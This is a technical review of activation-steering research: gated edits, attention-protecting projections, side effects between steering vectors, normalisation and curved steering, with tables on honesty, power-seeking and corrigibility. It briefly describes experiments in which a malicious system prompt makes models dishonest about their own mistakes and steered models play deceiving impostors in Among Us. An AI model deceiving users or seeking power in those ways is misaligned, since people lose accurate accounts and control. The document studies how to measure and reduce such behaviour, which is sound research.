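Adding a matching instruction to the prompt can reduce the steering strength needed. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination changed sentiment as much at a multiplier of 0.5 as steering alone did at about 1.5. Prompting alone had almost no effect on summary quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did.

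### Gated steering in larger models

Herbster and colleagues compared their two gated edits with adding a fixed vector in two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A malicious system prompt made the model dishonest about its own mistakes or dismissive toward upset users, and the steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion. An open model, GPT-oss-120B, scored the replies from 0 to 100. The researchers measured MMLU accuracy at the same steering strengths. These are the results for Llama:

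| Steering | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target if below threshold | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Reflect if below threshold | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

With a well-intentioned system prompt and no steering, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

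Herbster and colleagues conclude that gated steering preserves abilities better than a fixed vector. When steering for honesty, however, moving activations to a target reduced accuracy more than the fixed vector did. Reflection preserved abilities better than the fixed vector in both cases, but it also restored less honesty and compassion, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. A fairer comparison would adjust the strengths until each method made the model equally honest and then compare MMLU scores.

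That loss happened because many tokens in ordinary questions fell below the honesty threshold, so the method edited text that needed no correction. It is therefore worth measuring how often the gate opens on ordinary text before using any gated method, including ORBIT. In Qwen, steering for honesty by moving activations to a target lowered MMLU by only about 0.6 points.

The chosen target for honesty in Llama was also very high, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies. The researchers calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole replies, which vary less than individual tokens, so 36 is less extreme than it sounds. It was the highest value they tried, and the chosen strength for reflection was at the top of its range too, so neither search shows where the best strength lies.

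The clearest evidence for gating comes from a toxicity test that the researchers added after developing the methods. Adding a fixed vector, moving to a target and reflection all reduced toxicity in Llama by similar amounts. A judge then compared steered replies to general instructions with unsteered ones, where a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. The fixed vector's win rate was 6% at the strength used to reduce toxicity, while moving to a target kept it between 44% and 51% at every strength tested, and reflection kept it between 49% and 53%. However, the researchers steered at layer 26 when measuring toxicity and at layer 29 when measuring these win rates.

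Gating also helped in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, the fixed vector made Llama less coherent and raised the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18%. Reflection caused the least repetition. A therapy assistant could pass single-question tests and still fail this way, so its tests should include conversations of realistic length.

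Losing ability can also make a model's behaviour look better than it is. Herbster and colleagues steered two impostors toward honesty in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. The researchers attribute this to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces ability. But the target method lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may have lost some games by playing badly, which makes the reflection result better evidence of honesty.

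Much of the effect depended on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When the researchers steered only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins. If so, it might also weaken useful instructions or facts in the prompt, which researchers could check by asking the model about them directly.

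ORBIT edits only the newest token at each step. Ghasemi and colleagues used TinyBench to test its effect on the model's abilities. TinyBench contains short versions of six tests: ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. In Llama-3.2-3B, scores stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's on most tests, whether they steered one, two or three attributes. They report similar results for Qwen-2.5-7B.

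These results are encouraging, especially because they include written maths solutions. But each score averages three combinations of attributes, which could hide a harmful one, and small differences on short tests are hard to distinguish from chance. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that restricting the edit to a subspace preserves general ability. To show that the subspace is the reason, they would need to compare ORBIT with another method that changes behaviour equally strongly.

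### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways without lowering its test scores. SteeringControl (also known as SteeringSafety), a 2025 benchmark by Siu and colleagues, measures these side effects. According to Herbster and colleagues, it covers 17 safety datasets and shows that steering one behaviour often changes others substantially. They also point out that it doesn't test whether the steered text remains coherent. A full evaluation therefore needs to test ability, coherence and unrelated behaviours.

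For the therapy assistant, those behaviours should include refusing harmful requests. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues showing that even harmless steering can make a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Steering toward warmth could have a similar effect, since training for warmth can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests.

### Protecting attention

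Instead of only measuring damage afterwards, one can remove the parts of a steering vector that are likely to cause it. Luo and colleagues do this for a kind of steering that acts inside attention. An attention head decides how much token i draws from token j by comparing a query vector qᵢ with a key vector kⱼ:

score = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding a steering vector r to the query, with strength λ, changes token j's score by λr·kⱼ/√d. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so steering affects the weights only if this change differs between tokens.

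Attention usually concentrates on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. They found that steering often moved attention from the focus to the tail, more so at higher strengths. This could explain how a steered model can overlook details such as the price of a pizza.

SKOP removes the parts of the steering vector that cause this shift. In an invented example, two focus tokens, a price and a quantity, have keys (2, 1) and (2, 0), and a filler word in the tail has the key (0, 0.5). Ignoring the scale factor, a steering vector of (−1, 1) changes their attention scores by −1, −2 and +0.5, so attention shifts toward the filler word.

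1. Subtract the tail key from each focus key. This gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5).
2. Find the directions that account for at least 90% of the squared length of these differences. Here the first axis alone accounts for 94%.
3. Remove the steering vector's projection on those directions. This leaves (0, 1).

The scores now change by +1, 0 and +0.5. Steering still moves attention from the quantity to the price, but on average it no longer favours the filler word over the focus tokens. SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads where steering would disturb the balance most.

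The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 1 to 4. The other scores are out of 100, and the last three measure general ability:

| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
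| CAA | 2.49 | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Angular Steering | 2.13 | 2.18 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 3.22 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 2.51 | 3.19 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all the behavioural effect of query steering and reduced the loss on GSM8K from 53 points to 9. The unprotected methods lost especially large amounts of ability because Luo and colleagues chose each strength for its effect on behaviour, with no capability budget. CAA lost 61 points on GSM8K, compared with an average of 10 in Raj's study, where a budget limited the strength. But SKOP preserved more ability than unprotected query steering across the range of strengths they tried, so its advantage doesn't depend on this choice.

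SKOP's protection also helped when the model had to find a fact in a long text while being steered to put quotation marks around its reply. At 16,000 tokens, the unsteered model found the fact 97.8% of the time. Unprotected query steering lowered this to 72.6%, while SKOP kept it at 88.2%. SKOP also produced the quotation marks in 71.6% of replies at that length, compared with 36.4% for unprotected steering. This matters for an assistant that has to remember something a patient said much earlier, although the test covered only one model and one formatting instruction.

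SKOP can't be applied directly to the CAA vectors used in most of this report. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the queries, the keys and the MLP inputs at once, so there is no single term to correct.

### Leaving ordinary inputs alone

A null-space constraint is stricter because it makes the edit zero on a chosen set of ordinary activations. The null space here is the set of all directions perpendicular to those activations. AlphaSteer uses this constraint to steer refusal in the residual stream.

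For example, suppose that ordinary activations vary only along the first two axes, while activations from harmful requests also have a nonzero third coordinate. We multiply a fixed vector v by the third coordinate before adding it. An ordinary activation such as (3, 4, 0) then stays the same, while (3, 4, 2) moves by 2v. With real activations, the separation is only approximate, because ordinary text varies at least slightly in many directions.

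This suits refusal, where the aim is to change only the response to harmful requests. It suits warmth less well, because a warm assistant should also reply differently to ordinary messages, and a constraint that protected all of them would block that change.

Luo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they adapted AlphaSteer's construction to attention keys. They removed the steering vector's components along the directions in which keys vary most on ordinary tasks. Removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of this variation preserved the model's abilities but eliminated most of the steering effect. The directions that matter for ordinary tasks can therefore overlap heavily with those needed for steering, which is why SKOP protects only the balance between focus and tail tokens. This result doesn't show that AlphaSteer itself is weak, since AlphaSteer works in a different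 space.

Protective projections can also undo orthogonality. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but removing the first axis from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. Anyone who combines a protective projection with orthogonal steering should therefore apply the projection and measure the cosines again before calculating the strengths.

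## Does steering behave like a sideways push?

Both claims of the sideways-push picture, that perpendicular content survives a push and that perpendicular pushes do not disturb each other, hold exactly at the layer where the push enters. If a direction u is perpendicular to the steering vector v, the steered activation's projection on u is

(h + αv)·u = h·u + α(v·u) = h·u

because v·u is 0. This holds for every activation and every strength. After that point, attention and the MLPs process the steered activation, and the algebra no longer guarantees anything.

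Two different things can go wrong in the later layers. Spillover means that steering toward warmth also changes sycophancy. Interaction means that steering toward warmth changes how well the sycophancy vector works. Four measurements are enough to calculate the interaction between two vectors A and B:

interaction = score(both) − score(A alone) − score(B alone) + score(neither)

The interaction is 0 if the separate effects add up. For the plain sum of Ogasawara and colleagues' warmth and anti-sycophancy vectors, the interaction was only −1 point for warmth. For sycophancy, it was 51.5 − 46.0 − 84.5 + 85.0 = 6 points, so the warmth vector undid 6 of the 39 points by which the anti-sycophancy vector had lowered sycophancy. Spillover was a much bigger problem because it lowered warmth by 35 points.

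### What normalisation does to everything else

Normalisation makes even perpendicular pushes interact. Suppose we add a perpendicular push of length 5 to an activation of length 10. The new length is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. The next layer receives the activation rescaled to a standard length, so the original content is 10/11.2 = 0.89 of its usual size. With a push of length 10, it is 0.71 of its usual size.

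All the original content shrinks by the same factor, so its proportions stay the same, but its absolute size can still matter. A neuron that responds only to inputs above 8 would respond to a value of 10, but not to the 7.1 that remains after the larger push.

A second push of 5, perpendicular to both the activation and the first push, raises the total length to √150, or about 12.2. This shrinks the first push's component of the normalised activation from 5/11.2 = 0.45 to 5/12.2 = 0.41, a drop of 9%, even though the two pushes have a cosine of 0.

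These effects depend on r, the length of the push divided by the length of the activation. One perpendicular push leaves the original content at 1/√(1 + r²) of its size:

| r | Original content after one push | Share of first push, alone | Share of first push, with an equal second push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.196 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
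| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

For a small push of size r, the loss of original content is about r²/2, so halving the push cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. At r = 0.2 the loss is only 2%, and normalisation hardly matters.

Small pushes can still build up across layers. Suppose we add two perpendicular vectors at each of 32 layers, and each vector is 0.1 times as long as the original activation. If nothing else changed, the total push along each direction would be 3.2 times the activation's length, and the combined push would be 4.5 times. The original content would shrink to 0.22 of its size. The true loss is smaller because the layers' own outputs also make the stream longer, but this buildup may explain part of the damage in Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments.

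The calculation assumes that the push is perpendicular to the activation. A push that points partly against the activation can shorten it, and normalisation then enlarges the other components. For example, changing (3, 4) to (0, 4) raises the second entry after normalisation from 1.13 to 1.41. Directional ablation can therefore strengthen the content it doesn't remove.

### Do cosines predict spillover?

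If the picture held throughout the model, spillover would be small between vectors with cosines near 0 and large between strongly overlapping ones. Raj tested this with seven behaviours in four models by steering one behaviour and measuring how the average probability of the matching answers changed for each of the other six. Testing all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in each model gave 1,176 measurements. The push was always 0.20 times the average length of the activations at the steered layer.

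Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to raise each other's behaviours, and opposed vectors tended to lower them. The rank correlation between cosine and spillover was 0.29 overall, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 in the individual models. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. Raj compared it with the results of all 5,040 possible reshufflings of the seven behaviour labels, and the reported p-value of 0.000198, or 1/5,040, is the smallest this test can give.

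The size of the cosine was almost useless for predicting spillover. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only magnitudes, the correlation fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Making vectors orthogonal to reduce spillover depends on this relationship between magnitudes, so this result weakens the case for doing so more than the first result supports it.

That may be too pessimistic, though. The average spillover was only about 3.6 percentage points at the worst depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 at the other six. Effects this small are hard to measure, and random errors make the smallest ones look larger, which would hide a real relationship. The test also used only one steering strength, and Raj never steered two behaviours at once, so this measured spillover but not interaction.

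Raj also tried random directions, scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did. Unlike the CAA vectors, they had almost no effect on the intended behaviour, so the weak link between cosine and spillover doesn't mean that steering is a general disturbance.

The relative length of the push was a much better guide to general damage. Its rank correlation with the increase in prediction errors on Wikipedia text was 0.82. If we can measure only one thing before combining vectors, the total length of the push is probably more useful than the cosines for predicting damage.

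### Orthogonal directions can meet again in later layers

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for spillover in the model's activations rather than its answers. They used the usual difference of means to find one direction that influences whether the model refuses a request, then trained a second, orthogonal direction that also influences refusal. They ablated one direction and measured the cosine between the activation and the other direction in every layer, at the last token of each of 128 requests.

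Ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. This drop must come from attention and the MLPs, which produce different outputs when one of the directions is missing. The ablation can't cause it directly, because removing one direction leaves the activation's projection on the other unchanged. Ablation also shortens the activation, but with the same projection, that would raise the cosine.

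Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if both of these equations hold at every layer in the set:

cos(activation, λ) = cos(activation with μ ablated, λ)

cos(activation, μ) = cos(activation with λ ablated, μ)

The ablation applies at every layer, so any effect that builds up across layers counts as a violation. The search for directions that avoid violations used a training penalty equal to the squared change in these cosines, averaged over the layers. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the resulting direction and the original one hardly affected each other.

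This experiment is a hard test of orthogonality because both directions concern the same behaviour. A component that contributes to refusal may well read from and write to both. Directions for different behaviours, such as warmth and conciseness, might interfere much less. The definition also covers ablation, not addition, and it concerns a direction's strength inside the model, which may not match the behaviour a user sees.

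The method would transfer easily. For a therapy assistant, one could add the warmth vector and check whether the activation's projection on the sycophancy direction changes in later layers. MAT-Steer, which penalises cosines between its vectors during training, could penalise this change instead. That would target the interference directly, but it would require running the later layers during training.

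### Why ordinary orthogonality may be the wrong measure

The dot product weights every axis of the residual stream equally, but later layers may not. RMSNorm's learned gains already scale the axes differently. With gains of 1 and 0.5, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) reach the next layer in the directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.6. We could correct for this by multiplying the steering vectors by the gains before measuring their cosine, but every attention block and MLP has its own gains, so the corrected cosine would apply to only one of them.

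More generally, weighting the dot product can change which vectors are perpendicular. If the second axis counts four times as much as the first, the product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 1 − 4 = −3, so they are no longer perpendicular. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) become perpendicular, with a product of 4 − 4 = 0, although their ordinary cosine is 0.6.

Park and colleagues' causal inner product is a way to choose such a measure based on what the directions mean. Under a causal inner product, two directions are perpendicular if their concepts can vary independently, such as the language of a text and whether it describes a man or a woman. One starts with independent concepts and looks for a geometry that fits them, whereas the usual reasoning assumes a geometry and uses it to decide which concepts are independent.

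Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that ordinary orthogonality can't establish causal independence, although their experiments also suggest that independent directions are almost orthogonal. These findings are compatible because, while independent directions may nearly always have cosines near 0, so do most unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, including some that later layers combine.

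A better measure may help only a little, since even the adjusted cosine in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* left most of the variation in side effects unexplained. No fixed inner product can represent a component that responds only above a threshold, because that component's response depends on the activation before steering.

### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

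Orthogonal vectors can even have the same effect. In one experiment, a researcher started with a vector that made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. The researcher added it at layer 8, recorded the resulting activations at layer 16, and trained new vectors to produce the same activations there. Each new vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code.

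This could happen even if the model has only one direction for code, d. The squared cosines between d and any set of mutually orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can have a typical cosine of up to √(1/800), or about 0.035. The later vectors had lengths of around 20, so one with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation 0.7 along d. The original vector, with length 7, would move it just as far if its cosine with d were 0.1.

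The effect of length fits this explanation, since the later vectors stopped producing code when the researcher shortened them to length 7. The results for averages fit it too. The average of the first 20 vectors didn't produce code, but its length was only about 4.5, because averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√20. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, they did produce code.

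The rest of each push made up almost all of its length but changed the output little, which remains puzzling. Perhaps the model is insensitive to directions in which its activations vary little. In an informal test on the older model GPT-2, random pushes changed the output far more when they followed the natural spread of activations than when they were spread evenly over all directions.

The experiment covers one small model, and the researcher trained the vectors on a single prompt, though the vectors also worked on other prompts. Still, it exposes a weakness in any method that requires only orthogonality. Such a method could find a warmth vector that is orthogonal to the sycophancy vector but still raises sycophancy. Wollschläger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with refusal, which was influenced by up to five orthogonal directions and by every mixture of them with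 positive weights.

### Why large pushes do damage

Many researchers explain the damage from strong steering with the activation manifold, the region that activations occupy in normal use. The later layers learned to process activations from this region, so they may handle others badly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned the idea into a formula. They assume that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how well the later layers can process it and which falls as steering moves it away from the manifold:

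D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m is the steering strength, m₀ is the strength at which validity peaks, and L and p determine how quickly validity falls. The values of m₀, L and p can differ between positive and negative strengths.

Validity then enters two curves:

preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b

utility = β_u·D(m) + b_u

Preference is the log-odds of an answer that shows the attribute against one that doesn't. Utility is the log-odds that the model writes either answer rather than something else. α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the preference direction, and the remaining letters are constants. Only preference contains the term αm, because Xu and colleagues assume that the push is perpendicular to the utility direction. Utility still falls because validity falls.

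The following numbers are invented, with α = 1, L = 16, p = 1, β_u = 5 and the other constants at 0:

| Strength m | Validity | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

At first, preference rises almost in proportion to the steering strength m and utility barely changes, as in the sideways-push picture. By m = 4, preference has stopped rising and utility has halved. Increasing m further lowers both.

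Xu and colleagues compared these curves with measurements from Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 14. The tests covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. As steering strength increased, preference changed almost linearly, then bent, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength. For steering vectors, the formulas accounted for 93% to 99% of the variation in preference and 97% to 99% of the variation in utility. Scaling up weight updates produced curves of the same shape, so this kind of damage isn't unique to steering.

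The close fit is weaker evidence for the manifold than it looks, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters, counting separate constants for positive and negative strengths. That is a lot for a smooth curve with a few bends. The researchers also didn't measure how far the steered activations were from the manifold.

Normalisation alone produces a curve of the same family. If we set m₀ = 0, p = ½ and L to the squared ratio of the activation's length to the vector's length, D(m) becomes the factor 1/√(1 + r²) from the table on normalisation. The term m·D(m) then rises steadily and levels off, as preference does. Rescaling by normalisation could therefore explain part of what looks like activations leaving a learned region.

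Xu and colleagues also trained steering vectors to raise preference while keeping both answers likely. On AxBench, they averaged ratings for the concept, instruction-following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. Their vectors scored about 1.65 in both models, while difference-of-means vectors scored 1.06 and 1.00. The best rival training method scored 1.56 and 1.64, so most of the gain over difference of means comes from training the vector at all rather than from this particular objective.

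### Moving activations back to the manifold

A more direct test is to bring steered activations back to normal and see whether the text improves. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. Diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case activations.

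The correction mixes a steered activation with an equal share of noise, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should look like a natural activation but keep most of the steered meaning. The tests covered personality traits, sentiment and 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts. In Llama 8B, the correction gave stronger steering at the same fluency for the features and all three personality traits, so it does more than weaken the push.

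The correction helped most when the push was at least as long as the average activation. At those lengths, normalisation alone would shrink the original content to 0.71 of its size or less, and we expect the sideways-push picture to fail. Versions of the diffusion model trained with more computation also improved sentiment steering more, which suggests that modelling the natural distribution more accurately helps.

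Better fluency doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge. The diffusion model processes each token's activation separately, without the prompt, so it could replace an unusual but correct detail with a typical one. Even without steering, replacing activations with corrected versions slightly increased the language model's prediction errors. The researchers suggest also giving the diffusion model the original activation, to preserve more information.

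A corrected activation probably also has a more normal length, so it would be useful to compare this method with simply rescaling the steered activation, which takes far less computation. The corrector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it 20 times for every token takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the language model.

### When the natural path is curved

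If a concept's values lie on a curve, even a well-chosen straight push eventually leaves it. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, which is still close to the circle. The midpoint from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and isn't close to any day. Short steps along a curve are almost straight, so a straight push can work well at low strength and badly at high strength.

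In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

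Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the right kind of answer. The researchers scored each path by how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering, so lower is better:

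| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, following the curve reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8.

This result partly follows from the method, because the curve passes through averages of natural activations. The reverse experiment is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. In all four tasks, the resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, they matched it with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

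Another experiment tested control of two properties at once. The prompt was a random walk over a 5×5 grid of words. The model had to work out the grid from the sequence, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the row of the predicted word and kept the column nearly constant, while moving along the other did the opposite. Straight-line steering instead jumped between the endpoints.

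This offers another way to separate two objectives by treating them as coordinates on a surface instead of as fixed directions at right angles. The direction of each push then depends on the position on the surface. It is unknown whether warmth and sycophancy form such a surface. Fitting one would take examples of every combination of warmth and sycophancy levels, including warm replies that disagree with the user, which are scarce.

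The experiment also differs from ordinary steering. Its straight-line method replaced each activation with a point between two averages, which discards details of the particular prompt, whereas CAA adds a fixed vector to the existing activation. The experiment is good evidence that long straight paths can pass through activations the model wouldn't normally produce, but it doesn't measure how far a typical CAA push moves activations outside their normal range.

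### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied curved steering to behaviours closer to the ones in the rest of this reference. Their method works in four steps:

1. Fit a low-dimensional curved surface to the activations with kernel PCA, which finds the main directions of variation after a nonlinear transformation. Here the transformation uses polynomials of degree 2 or 3.
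2. Convert the current activation to coordinates on this surface, and store the remainder that the surface doesn't capture.
3. Add a fixed push in the new coordinates.
4. Convert back, and add the remainder.

The push is straight in the new coordinates but curved in activation space, so its direction and length there depend on the starting point. The method doesn't change anything outside the surface, so a version of the claim that a push leaves other content alone still holds.

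The table shows how far each method could move each behaviour in two small models. The first four rows are changes in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four are changes in a judge's score out of 100 for written replies:

| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
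| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Curved steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In written replies, it did better in three, worse in four and tied in one, so the claim that it consistently outperforms linear steering holds only for multiple choice. Linear steering also had almost no effect on Phi's multiple-choice answers, which may mean that its vectors or strengths were poorly chosen. The comparisons use the largest effect each method reached, without holding both to the same limit on text quality.

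Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly. They trained neural networks to compress the activations, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points in the learned geometry by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often far above 1. However, as they define it, the straight-line distance is between compressed points, while the path length reflects how far the reconstructed activations move. If decompression stretched everything fivefold, the ratio would be 5 even in a flat space, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the space is curved.

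Their tests on artificial data are clearer, but they vary both the curvature and the length of the push relative to the size of the data. They placed points on spheres of radius 10/κ, where κ is the curvature. Straight and curved steering performed similarly below a curvature of 2, but straight steering became much worse above about 8. The strongest push, 20, was a fifth of the sphere's radius at a curvature of 0.1 and 40 times the radius at a curvature of 20 (before they projected the data into 512 dimensions).

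Using real activations from Llama, they divided the negative examples for corrigibility into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one. A single fixed vector is then a compromise between groups of inputs, even at low strength and even when it is orthogonal to the vectors for other attributes.

### The strengths and layers at which the picture holds

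Beyond the steered layer, the sideways-push picture is a reasonable approximation for pushes up to about 0.2 times the length of the activation. At that strength, normalisation removes only 2% of the original content, and Raj measured an average spillover of less than 4 percentage points. Raj tested spillover only at this strength, so 0.2 is not a measured threshold, and individual pairs of behaviours can have more spillover than the average.

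As the push grows from 0.2 to 1 times the length of the activation, the loss from normalisation grows from 2% to 29%. None of these studies measured how interaction changes over that range. Once the push is as long as the activation, we should expect the sideways-push description to be inaccurate. The relevant length is that of the whole push, including every vector and every layer, and even a push that is short enough still needs a capability test.

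Spillover in Raj's experiment also varied with depth. It peaked about 42% of the way through the model, where it was two to six times as large as at the other depths. In three of the four models, steering worked best at layers between 35% and 52% of the way through. The layers that respond most to the intended push thus seem to respond most to unintended ones too, so steering at a layer with less spillover may also weaken the intended effect. The fourth model, Qwen2.5, steered best at 63% to 70%, but the spillover figures are averages over all four models and don't show whether its spillover also peaked later.

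Limiting a push to 0.2 times the activation's length leaves much less room for separating two similar attributes than for steering one. If the attributes' directions are perpendicular, the push can raise one projection and lower the other by 0.14 times the activation's length. If the directions have a cosine of 0.87, it can raise one and lower the other by only 0.05 times that length.
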